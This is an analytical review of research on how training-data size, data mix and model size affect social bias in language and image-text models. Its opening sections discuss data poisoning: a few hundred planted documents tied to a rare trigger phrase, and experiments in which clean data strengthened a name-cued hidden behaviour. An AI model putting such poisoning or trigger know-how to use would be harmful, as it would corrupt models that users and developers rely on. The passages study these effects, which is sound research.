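The experiment by Souly and colleagues does not show that a few hundred prejudiced documents can bias a model of any size. Clean text almost never contains the rare phrase used in the experiment, so adding more of it does not teach the model what should normally follow that phrase. Stereotypes may respond differently to added text, because words such as "nurse" and "carpenter" appear in millions of ordinary sentences, many of which contradict the stereotype. This is an inference from how training works, as the experiment did not test stereotypes.

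Applying the earlier mixing formula separately to each context shows the difference. If an occupation has 10,000 evenly split mentions, adding 250 masculine ones raises the masculine share to 51.2%. With a million evenly split mentions, the same 250 raise it to only 50.01%. But if a rare phrase appears in only 250 documents, always followed by gibberish, then gibberish follows it 100% of the time, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion.

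There is some theoretical support for this distinction. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on the number of corrupted examples a learner can withstand. If the best possible learner needs n clean examples to make a certain prediction reliably, and the training set contains N examples, then

tolerable corrupted examples ≤ constant × N / n

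If the number of clean examples needed to learn a prediction (n) stays the same, the limit on corrupted examples grows in proportion to the training set. Ignoring the constant, a prediction that takes 100 clean examples to learn could still be learned despite up to about 100 corrupted ones in a set of 10,000, and up to about 10,000 in a set of a million. Wang and colleagues proved this rule for several simple classification problems and conjecture that it holds generally.

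One of those problems also shows why rare phrases are vulnerable. If knowing about one input doesn't help a learner with any other, the learner must see every input, and N/n is roughly the number of times each one appears. A phrase that never appears in clean text then has no protection. Language models are much more complicated than these problems, so the theory makes the distinction more plausible but does not prove it for stereotypes.

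The distinction is also a matter of degree. The name of a small ethnic group may appear in only a few hundred documents, most of them copied from or inspired by the same hostile source. A model has little else to learn from, so the name would work more like the rare phrase than like "nurse". Adding billions of tokens about other subjects would not help much, but adding a few hundred accurate documents about the group might. Natural skew also differs from planted skew because a larger crawl normally brings in more stereotyped text along with everything else, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the number of planted documents fixed as the corpus grew.

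### When clean text strengthens an effect

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean text strengthened an unwanted behaviour instead of weakening it. In one case, the researchers trained a model further on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each beginning with the name Michael and answered with an American bird name that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. When "Michael" asked general questions, the model answered like someone from that century 8.1% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 requests from other names, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for everyone else.

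In another experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German generated lists of numbers. A second copy of that model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, all addressed to Michael, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect, so the extra training steps were not the cause.

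The explanation Clarke and colleagues propose is that the skewed examples are ambiguous. Every old-fashioned answer comes with both a question about birds and the name Michael, so the model cannot tell which of them calls for the old-fashioned style. It attributes the style to the questions about birds, and little of it shows up in conversations about other things. The clean examples contain the same kind of question without the style, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The researchers express this in a simple formula:

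strength of the effect = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

Here P is the number of skewed examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity between the two, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With 5,000 skewed examples and illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 3% with no clean examples, 63% with 5,000 closely matched ones and 76% with 100,000. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3% however many there are.

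The results were mostly consistent across experiments. General instructions and answers, used as the only clean data, produced no German and almost no nineteenth-century style. In a third experiment, where the skewed examples were answers that cheated on a task, general instructions raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 9.7%, while closely matched clean examples raised it to 15.7%. The German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the distinguishing cue, the names, from the number lists.

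As an earlier section explained, adding balanced text in a recognisable style may leave a skew untouched in other styles. These results suggest that it could even strengthen the skew in those styles. If most of the skewed text about nurses came from one forum, adding even-handed text from elsewhere might reduce the bias in ordinary test sentences but increase it when the prompt is written like a forum post.

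It is unclear how likely this is in practice. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a simple image classifier, and they did not test pretraining. In most of the language experiments, they trained only a small set of added parameters. The German answers did not appear with a simpler training algorithm, and one of the models learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had at least 50,000 skewed examples. They also cite a 2025 experiment on a related kind of training, in which the unwanted trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the examples came from an unbiased source. Web text rarely has a cue as clean as the name Michael, because stereotypes about nurses and text that contradicts them both appear in novels, jokes, news reports and forums.

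## When bias appears during training and whether more tokens change it

To find out when a model's bias appeared, researchers can run the same bias test on every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and plot the score against the number of tokens processed so far. Testing only the finished model can't show whether the bias appeared in the first days of training or kept growing until the last. If more text of the same kind dilutes the bias, the score should fall as training continues, and if it deepens the bias, the score should keep rising.

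Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that researchers should study models as snapshots of a process. They point to work on memorisation, where half-trained copies of a large model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the large model would finally memorise.

Checkpoints from one training run differ in two ways from models trained on corpora of different sizes. First, developers normally shuffle their text before training, so a checkpoint at 300 billion tokens has processed roughly the same mix as one at 3 trillion. Comparing the two isolates the effect of quantity, whereas corpora that grow in the ordinary way also change in make-up. Second, developers usually shrink the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, as training goes on. An early checkpoint has missed most of this reduction, while a model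 trained to completion on 300 billion tokens would have gone through all of it.

### The early rise

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints. They followed Olmo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training, and Pythia models through pretraining. Their main tests were StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs. The table shows CrowS-Pairs bias scores for the smallest Olmo 2 model, overall and for five of the categories.

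| Category (pairs) | Untrained | 21 billion tokens | 273 billion | 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,677) | 46.1% | 54.9% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
| Race (508) | 52.6% | 55.5% | 58.5% | 59.4% |
| Gender (320) | 56.9% | 59.7% | 63.4% | 64.7% |
| Socioeconomic status (190) | 47.4% | 67.9% | 63.2% | 71.1% |
| Religion (111) | 20.7% | 34.2% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Physical appearance (72) | 43.1% | 59.7% | 66.7% | 62.5% |

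Yahia and colleagues place the sharpest rise within the first 273 billion tokens, or 6.8% of pretraining. The overall score rose 12 points in that stretch and 1.6 points in the remaining 93%. The larger Olmo 2 models and Pythia showed the same general pattern.

What counts as "early" depends on the length of the run. The filtered C4 corpus contains 156 billion tokens, so one pass through it would end before this early period does. Comparing a corpus of 10 billion tokens with one of 300 billion might well show that more text brings more bias, while comparing 300 billion with 4 trillion would show little difference. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on 300 billion tokens in total, went from 43.6% to 52.7% in the first 8% of training and finished at 55.9%.

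Part of the rise may be unrelated to stereotypes. A model that chose at random would score about 50%, but this one started at 20.7% on religion. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so its choice between two sentences presumably depends on how the vocabulary happens to split them. As learned associations replace this effect during training, the religion score moves towards 50%, but that probably doesn't mean the model has become less biased.

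The corpus provides better evidence that the model is learning stereotypes. For each test pair, Yahia and colleagues compared how strongly the word for the group is associated with the stereotyped term and with the alternative, such as "Italy" with "lazy" and with "diligent". They measured association by pointwise mutual information in a sample of the training text, counting words within 40 words of each other. Then they checked whether the model preferred the stereotype more often on pairs where the stereotyped association was also stronger in the corpus, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no such correlation. In both Olmo 2 and Pythia it was consistently present from step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, and in Olmo 2 it stayed fairly stable through post-training. This timing is consistent with the word patterns causing the preferences,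 but Yahia and colleagues cannot show that they did, because they did not change the corpus.

Gender bias appears even sooner. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models, which brought the total, including the originals, to ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to get grammatical gender right and shifted suddenly to a strong preference for male words on a simple co-occurrence test. By step 1,000, a model had processed only about 2 billion tokens. The CrowS-Pairs gender score, which covers more varied stereotypes, also rose around then, but less sharply.

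### Why the curve flattens

In theory, bias should plateau during training, because minimizing the loss stops changing a model's predictions once they match the proportions in its corpus. Common words such as "nurse" appear often enough for the model to reach that point early.

Between 273 billion and 4 trillion tokens, the smallest Olmo 2 model got better at following sentences, but its gender score ended slightly higher. It improved from 58.6% to 65.7% on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns and similar references. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage, fell from 6.6 to 4.8. These results are some evidence against Ali and colleagues' idea that a stronger model can stop using gender as a shortcut once it follows the sentence.

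Scores still rise slightly during the plateau. Neighbouring checkpoints can differ by more than two points, so averages are safer to compare than single scores. The checkpoints from 273 billion to about 1.4 trillion tokens average 58.0% on CrowS-Pairs, and the later ones average 59.4%. This rise of 1.4 points is small for so much extra text, and it could come from a few pairs on which the model had almost no preference. On this evidence, the skew persists as tokens accumulate, with no sign of dilution and at most a faint sign of strengthening.

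Could the falling learning rate have produced the plateau? If later text moves the model less, its score will hold still whatever that text contains. The Pythia models used a cosine schedule, in which, after a short warm-up,

learning rate ≈ peak × (1 + cos(π × fraction of training completed)) / 2

After 7% of training, the learning rate is still about 99% of its peak, so a schedule of this kind cannot explain why the score's rise slows so early. The schedule may help keep the score flat near the end, when the learning rate is small. A cleaner test would hold the rate constant, or train separate models to completion on different amounts of the same mix.

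The bias score also doesn't measure how strong each preference is, so a model's preferences could grow stronger on the same 60% of pairs without changing its score.

These tests also don't require the model to write anything. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, the question-answering test, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. The two smaller Olmo 2 models also strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. BBQ's stereotyped answers are spread about evenly across A, B and C, so favouring certain letters pulls the bias score towards zero even in a biased model. The evidence for a plateau therefore rests on sentence probabilities, in models of at most 13 billion parameters. Developers now train much larger models, which might keep learning fine distinctions for longer.

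### Stable averages, unstable parts

Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, nine of them from the PolyPythias collection, to see how much of a model's bias is due to chance. All ten models had the same design and corpus but different random seeds, which determine the initial parameter values and the order of the training text. In every model, the bias scores rose early in training and then flattened. Final scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet.

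Scores for single categories varied far more. For physical appearance, the lowest model scored 45.8% and the highest 65.3%, a gap of 19.44 percentage points. The lowest would appear slightly anti-stereotyped and the highest strongly biased, though both were trained on the same text.

However, the physical-appearance category has only 72 pairs, so the whole gap amounts to 14 pairs. If each model had chosen at random, with a 57% chance of picking the stereotype in each pair, the standard deviation between models would have been 5.8 points, close to the actual 5.9. Gender, with 320 pairs, had a range of only 4.4 points. *PolyPythias* also attributes the large variation in its gender scores to unreliable tests, and the physical-appearance figures give little reason to look for a cause beyond chance.

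Averages can also hide biases that cancel out. The ten models had a nearly neutral mean CrowS-Pairs score of 51.3%, but this combines 72% for disability with 38% for religion.

Some of the difference between seeds may reflect training that went wrong. In *PolyPythias*, two of the ten runs at this size, seeds 3 and 4, had unusual accuracy and sudden jumps in the loss. The same two have the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores in the later study, 50.1% and 48.8%. Two runs are weak evidence, but if a model learns stereotypes along with the rest of the language, a disrupted run might well learn both less thoroughly. Choosing a seed for its low bias score would not be much of a remedy, because the seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the ranking of the seeds kept changing during training.

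The plateau may disappear when bias is measured for single occupations. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) studied BERT and the related model RoBERTa, which both learn by filling in blanks. For each of 923 professions, they gave the model a sentence such as "___ is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". These ratios kept changing long after the loss had levelled off. In RoBERTa, the ratio's standard deviation over the second half of training ranged from 21% of its mean for the steadiest profession to 95% for the least steady. The professions most associated with "he" were only loosely consistent across separate BERT runs, with a correlation of about 0.6.

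One sentence per profession is a noisy measure, but Tang and Jiang found almost no relation between how often a profession appears in books and how steady its ratio was, which is a problem for a simple theory in which common words settle first. A benchmark score based on hundreds of pairs can stay stable while the ratio for any particular profession changes from week to week, because small movements in opposite directions would cancel.

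### Different text, same number of tokens

Comparing checkpoints holds the mix of text fixed, so Yahia and colleagues varied the mix using DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on different data recipes. They compared 25 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Three of the recipes blend Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus, in different proportions. The table compares models trained on these blends with models trained on each corpus alone.

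| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

On StereoSet, the blend with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher than either corpus alone, but this could easily be chance. Each score comes from a single run and has a margin of error of about two points, and the ten Pythia seeds differed by almost three points on the same test. On CrowS-Pairs, the scores rise steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline, as a simple mixing rule would suggest. If the StereoSet peak is real, nobody could predict the bias of a mixture from the bias of the corpora in it.

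Filtering had no consistent effect either. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for DCLM-Baseline. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. These results support Biderman and colleagues' complaint that the field has no theory for predicting what training data would produce a chosen level of bias.

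Across all 25 recipes, which used the same number of tokens, CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%. That spread of almost 8 points is larger than the 1.6 points that the smallest Olmo 2 model gained while its tokens increased fifteenfold. Some of the spread is random variation, since the standard deviation was 1.8 points across recipes and 1.2 across the smaller Pythia models that differed only in seed. Still, the choice of text seems to matter more than the amount once a model has processed a few hundred billion tokens.

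### Inside the model after post-training

The smallest Olmo 2 model scored 59.7% on CrowS-Pairs both at the end of pretraining and after all of its post-training. Post-training could still have changed how the model produces that score, so Yahia and colleagues examined the internal workings of this model and two others of similar size, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

Their method, activation patching, runs each pair of StereoSet sentences through the model three times. The first run is normal. In the second, random noise blurs the word for the group. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal state, such as the values at that word in the first layer, to what it was in the normal run. If restoring a state brings the stereotyped preference back, that state helps to produce it:

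share recovered = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (normal preference − preference with noise)

Before post-training, Olmo 2's gender preference was 0.241, measured as the average gap in log-probability per token. Noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the first-layer state recovered 70% of the drop, compared with 69% after post-training. Yahia and colleagues also swapped states between the models from before and after post-training. At that position, the transplanted states worked almost as well as each model's own, differing by at most 2.4 percentage points, so post-training left these states nearly interchangeable.

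The preferences changed a little, in no consistent direction. For professions, the preference grew by 14% in Olmo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2, though the Llama 3.2 change was within the margin of error.

The noise removed only about 40% of the gender preference in Olmo 2, leaving much of it unexplained. Either the noise did not fully hide the word, or the model partly favours the stereotyped wording regardless of whom the sentence is about. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to happen during pretraining, but their evidence does not establish this because they tested only the developers' ordinary post-training. A method aimed specifically at stereotypes might do more. A model's behaviour can also change while its sentence scores stay the same. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, found that every stage of Olmo 3's post-training made its stories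 more likely to feature women.

### Small models that reread their text

Large models usually go through most of their corpus only once, so each step brings new text. Two studies instead trained small models on many passes through a small corpus, which shows what longer training does when the text stays the same.

van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, with 40 passes through the text. They measured gender bias in two places. One was the model's word vectors. The other was its handling of whole sentences, for example whether it represented "A janitor is playing the guitar" more like the same sentence with "man" or with "woman". The sentence measure levelled off within the first pass and stayed there for the other 39. The bias in the word vectors kept growing for much longer and flattened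 only in the last 20 passes, after a cut in the learning rate. An association can therefore deepen inside a model while a test of its behaviour shows a plateau.

Rarer words also took longer to acquire a gender association. "Nurse", which appeared 783 times in the corpus, acquired a female association earlier than "receptionist", which appeared 66 times, though the corpus also links "nurse" more strongly to female words. *The Birth of Bias* suggests that gender bias has probably finished forming in much larger models, but biases that depend on infrequent words may not have. An overall score dominated by common words would not reveal those biases.

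The study also found that gender bias became easier to remove with longer training. The researchers repeatedly deleted from the word vectors whatever direction best separated male words from female ones. The model was more biased after 40 passes through the training data than after one, but the deletion worked much better, cutting the average sentence bias from around 0.3 to just above 0.01. This seems to be because gender information had become concentrated. By then a single number in each vector was enough to tell male words from female ones about 90% of the time, so there was a clear target to remove. The first deletion increased the male associations in the word vectors while reducing the female ones, and it took several rounds to reduce both. These results come from one small model and one technique.

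Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained a small relative of BERT on 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by the age of 13. They measured bias with a single score that combined CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The model picked up bias early and then levelled off, while its grasp of language improved more gradually. Elsewhere they describe the same model's bias as growing steadily, so it is unclear how flat the plateau was.

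They then enlarged the corpus by 59% in two ways. One version added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, and the other added the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. Both slowed the model's learning of the language, but the swapped sentences clearly reduced the bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly. The result held across four random seeds. Trhlik and colleagues also found that deleting toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, reduced bias substantially more than deleting an equal number of harmless ones.

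## Experiments with larger datasets and larger models

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model took about 430 times as much. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared eight Llama base models in *Explicit vs. Implicit*. As data and parameters grew, the models agreed with openly stated stereotypes less often but made more stereotyped associations in an indirect test. Either change could come from the text, the parameters, the compute, or anything else Meta altered between generations.

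A test that isolates the effect of corpus size would keep the model design and the mix of text fixed. The simplest way to fix the mix is to draw the smaller corpus at random from the larger one. The test would also need several runs at each size, because the random seed alone can change bias scores. Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds, and the models' overall bias scores were up to four points apart.

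Even a well-controlled test cannot vary corpus size while holding both the amount of training and the number of passes through the corpus fixed. If each model goes through its corpus once, the model with the larger corpus gets more training, and if all models get the same amount of training, the one with the smaller corpus has to repeat its data. Checkpoints from a single run resemble the one-pass version, and their bias scores barely changed after the first few hundred billion tokens.

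Repeating full-sized training runs is expensive, so Trhlik and colleagues propose small models as substitutes. Their compact relative of BERT acquired bias in much the same pattern as standard BERT, and methods for reducing bias had similar effects on both. With small models, researchers can afford to vary one factor at a time, but they cannot observe what happens after trillions of tokens.

### Random samples from one crawl

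*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* comes close to the clean design, although its models learn from pictures with captions. Google DeepMind collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. The team removed harmful images and personal data but did not filter for quality or language. It trained models of three sizes on each set. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the models trained on the smallest set saw each example 100 times.

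These models turn images and captions into vectors, and training makes each image's vector similar to that of its caption. To label a new image, the model picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. The researchers had each model choose between "Male" and "Female" for random images from ImageNet, a standard collection of mostly objects and animals. Few of these images relate to gender, so an even split is a natural baseline. The table shows how often the models chose "Male".

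| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Medium | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Large | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

A hundredfold increase in data raised the figure by 2 points in the small model, lowered it by 2.7 points in the medium model and barely changed it in the large model. The sampling argument predicts this result, because a random sample of a crawl has the same skew as the whole crawl.

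More varied data helped with rare material. The medium model correctly identified the origin of 41.7% of photographs of household items when trained on 100 billion pairs, compared with 35.9% when trained for just as long on 10 billion. The effect on accuracy gaps between groups was less consistent. As the dataset grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, the gap between world regions shrank by 0.3 to 0.9 points, depending on the model. The gap between income levels fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points in the small model, rose from 29.7 to 30.4 in the medium one and stayed at about 32 in the large one.

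### The LAION models

Developers rarely enlarge a dataset by random sampling. LAION's makers, for example, loosened their caption filter when they expanded the dataset from 400 million image-caption pairs to about 2 billion, and the captions became slightly more hateful. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined how this expansion affected models by testing 14 saved versions of CLIP, a type of model OpenAI introduced for matching images with text.

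The test used 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset, in which people of four self-identified racial groups wear the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. For each face, the model chose among eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. A standard formula turned the similarities between the image and the labels into probabilities:

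probability of a label = exp(100 × its similarity) / sum of exp(100 × similarity) over all eight labels

The table shows how often "criminal" was the most probable label for men. The figure before the arrow is for the smaller dataset, and the figure after it is for the larger one. ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 have about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L-14 has 428 million.

| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
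|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

According to the paper's headline figures, the chance of being labelled criminal rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the larger model, and fell by 20% and 47%, respectively, in the smaller ones. These changes are in percentage points, and both decreases come from ViT-B-32. In ViT-B-16, the rate fell by about 40 points for Black men and 46 for Latino men.

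Most of the rise in "criminal" labels in ViT-L-14 came from faces that had received another insulting label. For Black men, "criminal" gained about as much as "suspicious person" lost, and the correct label, "human being", gained only 1 point. The correct label became more common for every group in both smaller models. In ViT-L-14, it gained 50 points for Asian men but lost 41 for Latina women and 56 for white women. In ViT-B-32, "criminal" fell by about 70 points for Black women, but "suspicious person" rose by 62. One insulting label can therefore become less common while most of the people in the photographs still receive an insulting label.

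The racial gap also changed differently from the overall rate. In ViT-B-32, the "criminal" label became rarer for everyone, but the gap between Black and white men widened from 10 points to 46, partly because the model trained on the smaller dataset gave nearly all men the label, which left little room for a gap. In ViT-L-14 the gap widened from 4 points to 16, and in ViT-B-16 it narrowed from 26 to 23.

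Birhane and colleagues attribute the harm directly to dataset scaling, but their evidence is weak. Only three of the five model designs were trained on both datasets, and only one of those three was large. Judging by the names of the saved models, those trained on the larger dataset also processed more pairs, 32 to 34 billion counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for the others. The researchers acknowledge that batch size and the number of passes through the data probably influenced the results, and that a different choice of labels or wording could easily reverse them.

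The formula helps explain why, because raising one label's similarity by 0.01 multiplies its probability relative to each of the others by 2.7. The photographs are so alike that a small shift in the vector for "a photo of a criminal" could change the most probable label for hundreds of faces.

The result is also hard to apply to language models. An image-text model has to choose one of the labels it is given, even if none fits a person in a grey T-shirt well. It also learns from captions rather than from whole arguments about crime and race. The LAION comparison shows that a larger dataset can worsen how a model treats people, but not that it generally does.

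### Which dataset, or how much of it

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets of between 12 million and 5 billion image-text pairs. They measured bias with association tests like those of Caliskan and colleagues, applied to images as well as words. They then used regression to estimate how much the effect sizes varied with the number of parameters, model design, dataset family and dataset size.

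Neither dataset size nor the number of parameters had a significant effect, but the family of datasets did. The lowest scores came from models trained on datasets such as CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". On average, effect sizes were 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data and 0.61 higher for those trained on a dataset that a neural network had filtered for quality. An earlier study of nine CLIP models had found less gender bias in those trained on larger datasets, but with so few models, the difference may have come from which datasets were used rather than from their size.

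Still, a regression on existing models is weaker evidence than an experiment. Once the regression allows each family of datasets its own level of bias, it can detect an effect of size only from differences within families, which leaves much less variation to analyze. Some of the 26 tests also compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A model trained on better-filtered data may associate flowers with pleasantness more strongly because it is a better model, and this raises its average score even though the association is harmless. Ghate and colleagues did find that models with stronger associations of this kind performed better on ordinary image tasks.

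*When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026), an abstract posted by George Washington University, gives some evidence that, for text, the choice of material matters more than its amount. The researchers continued BERT's pretraining on English text from individual decades between the 1910s and the 2010s, then compared the resulting models with surveys of attitudes to gender and with the real share of women in various occupations. They also trained models on a corpus that grew decade by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. These models behaved much like the ones trained on single decades, with a delay after major historical events. They did not match a 1950s survey steadily more closely as text accumulated.

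The result counts against the simple rule that more data brings a closer match to human attitudes, but it is little evidence about size alone, because each addition to the corpus came from a later decade. There is no obvious reason why text from the 1990s should help a model match the attitudes of the 1950s. The survey is also an unusual reference, because a model that matched it perfectly would share the prejudices of the 1950s. The model closest to the survey could therefore be the most biased by a moral standard.

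### Model size on fixed text

Model size is easier to isolate, because developers can train models of several sizes on identical text. Ali and colleagues did this with four versions of BERT, from 11 million to 110 million parameters. They trained each version separately on English Wikipedia, an English portion of Common Crawl, and a combination of the two, for 8,000 steps each time.

Their measure of gender bias corrects for a model's general preference for one pronoun:

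gap = ln(probability of "she" with the occupation / probability of "she" without it) − ln(the same ratio for "he")

Suppose revealing that the occupation is "nurse" raises a model's probability for "she" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers its probability for "he" from 0.6 to 0.3. The gap is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.39. A gap of zero means the occupation changes both probabilities by the same factor.

Across 28 occupations, the typical gap grew slightly with model size for models trained on Wikipedia and shrank for those trained on Common Crawl. It showed no consistent trend for models trained on both. Ali and colleagues found that "professor" appeared with masculine pronouns, and "model" with feminine ones, significantly more often in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl. Larger models trained on Wikipedia may have become more stereotyped because they learned these associations more accurately. That would not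 explain why the gap shrank on Common Crawl, which has its own stereotypes, such as a stronger link between "nurse" and feminine pronouns.

The researchers also had the models complete sentences about some 50 groups, such as "Muslim people are ___", and used another program to score how negative the 20 most probable words were. On both corpora, larger models gave more negative completions, and those trained on Common Crawl gave the most negative ones. Common Crawl also contained more negative sentences about nearly every group, so on this measure the difference between the models did match the difference between the corpora.

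The trend reversed after the models were trained further to detect toxic comments. Larger models then wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, and their error rates differed less between groups. This fits the argument that fairness improves as errors become rarer. But sentences with words such as "gay" and "homosexual" still had unusually high error rates at every model size, probably because those words often appeared in toxic sentences in the further training data. The test sentences also came from the same set of templates as the training sentences, which makes the task easier than moderating a real forum.

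These models are all tiny by current standards, and 8,000 steps is a short training run. The experiment is still useful because it shows two corpora producing opposite trends in the same measure. A comparison of model sizes on only one corpus would not have shown this.

### Ambiguous questions and newer models

The best-known early result on model size comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests published in 2022. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models showed more bias about gender, religion, race and nationality on these tests when the context was ambiguous. Ali and colleagues add that bias could decrease with size when the context was narrow and unambiguous.

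If a question is ambiguous, a model can rely only on the associations in its training corpus, which a larger model may have learned more precisely. Larger models are also better at using the answer when the text supplies it.

*EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapted the BBQ test to Spanish and Catalan, found a similar pattern. The 1.7-billion-parameter base version of EuroLLM, a European family of models, gave the best results on ambiguous questions in Spanish. The 9-billion-parameter version was much less accurate on them and more biased. But the small base models that did well on ambiguous questions did worst on questions whose answer was in the text, so their good results may come more from answering "unknown" often than from fairness.

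Other recent comparisons have mixed results. *EuroGEST* (2025) tested models for gender stereotypes in many European languages and found that the stereotypes grew stronger with model size in every family, including Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. In *AesBiasBench* (2025), where models judged the beauty of images for users of different identities, bias fell steadily between the 1-billion- and 38-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.5, but according to the paper, the larger models may also have learned from broader and more balanced data. In *Melange* (2026), another test with images, larger models were consistently fairer in one Qwen family, but not in all the other families. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that among base models from 2023 and earlier, larger ones often produced more toxic text.

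Two studies suggest that part of the disagreement comes from the questions models are asked. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested three families of small models on the BBQ bias benchmark. Accuracy rose with size in every family, from 49% to 89% in one of them, but bias followed no simple trend. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found that larger models had stronger preferences when they had to choose between two groups, but mostly not when they judged each group separately.

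The table compares the studies. Models from one family share a developer and much of their design, but not necessarily their training data. For example, in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the Llama 3.2 models were trained on 9 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Direction with greater scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* | Distinct image-text pairs, 1 to 100 billion | Mix of data, amount of training | Gender skews unchanged, coverage better |
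| Birhane and colleagues | Dataset, 400 million to 2 billion pairs | Model design | "Criminal" label rarer in two small designs, commoner in one large design |
| Ghate and colleagues | Data, design and size of 131 models | Tests, with statistical adjustment for the rest | No significant effect of data size or parameters |
| *When More Data Is Not Enough* | Period and amount of text | Starting model | No steady gain in match with attitudes |
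| Ali and colleagues | Parameters, 11 to 110 million | Text and training steps | Gender gap up on Wikipedia, down on Common Crawl; negative sentiment up; error gaps down |
| BIG-bench, as reported in *Inverse Scaling* | Model size | Test questions | Up in ambiguous contexts |
| *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* | EuroLLM, 1.7 to 9 billion parameters | Model family | Up on ambiguous questions |
| *EuroGEST* | Model size in several families | Family within each comparison | Up |
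| *AesBiasBench* | InternVL2.5, 1 to 38 billion parameters | Model family | Down |
| *Melange* | Model size in several families | Family within each comparison | Down in one family, mixed in others |
| Esiobu and colleagues | Model size in several families | Family and prompts | Toxicity often up, bias score mixed |
| Paxton and colleagues | Model size in three families | Family and questions | No simple trend |
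| Marcuzzi and colleagues | Size across 12 open models | Questions | Up in direct comparisons, mostly flat otherwise |
| Zhao and colleagues | Size, tokens and generation of Llama | Developer and test | Open agreement down, indirect association up |

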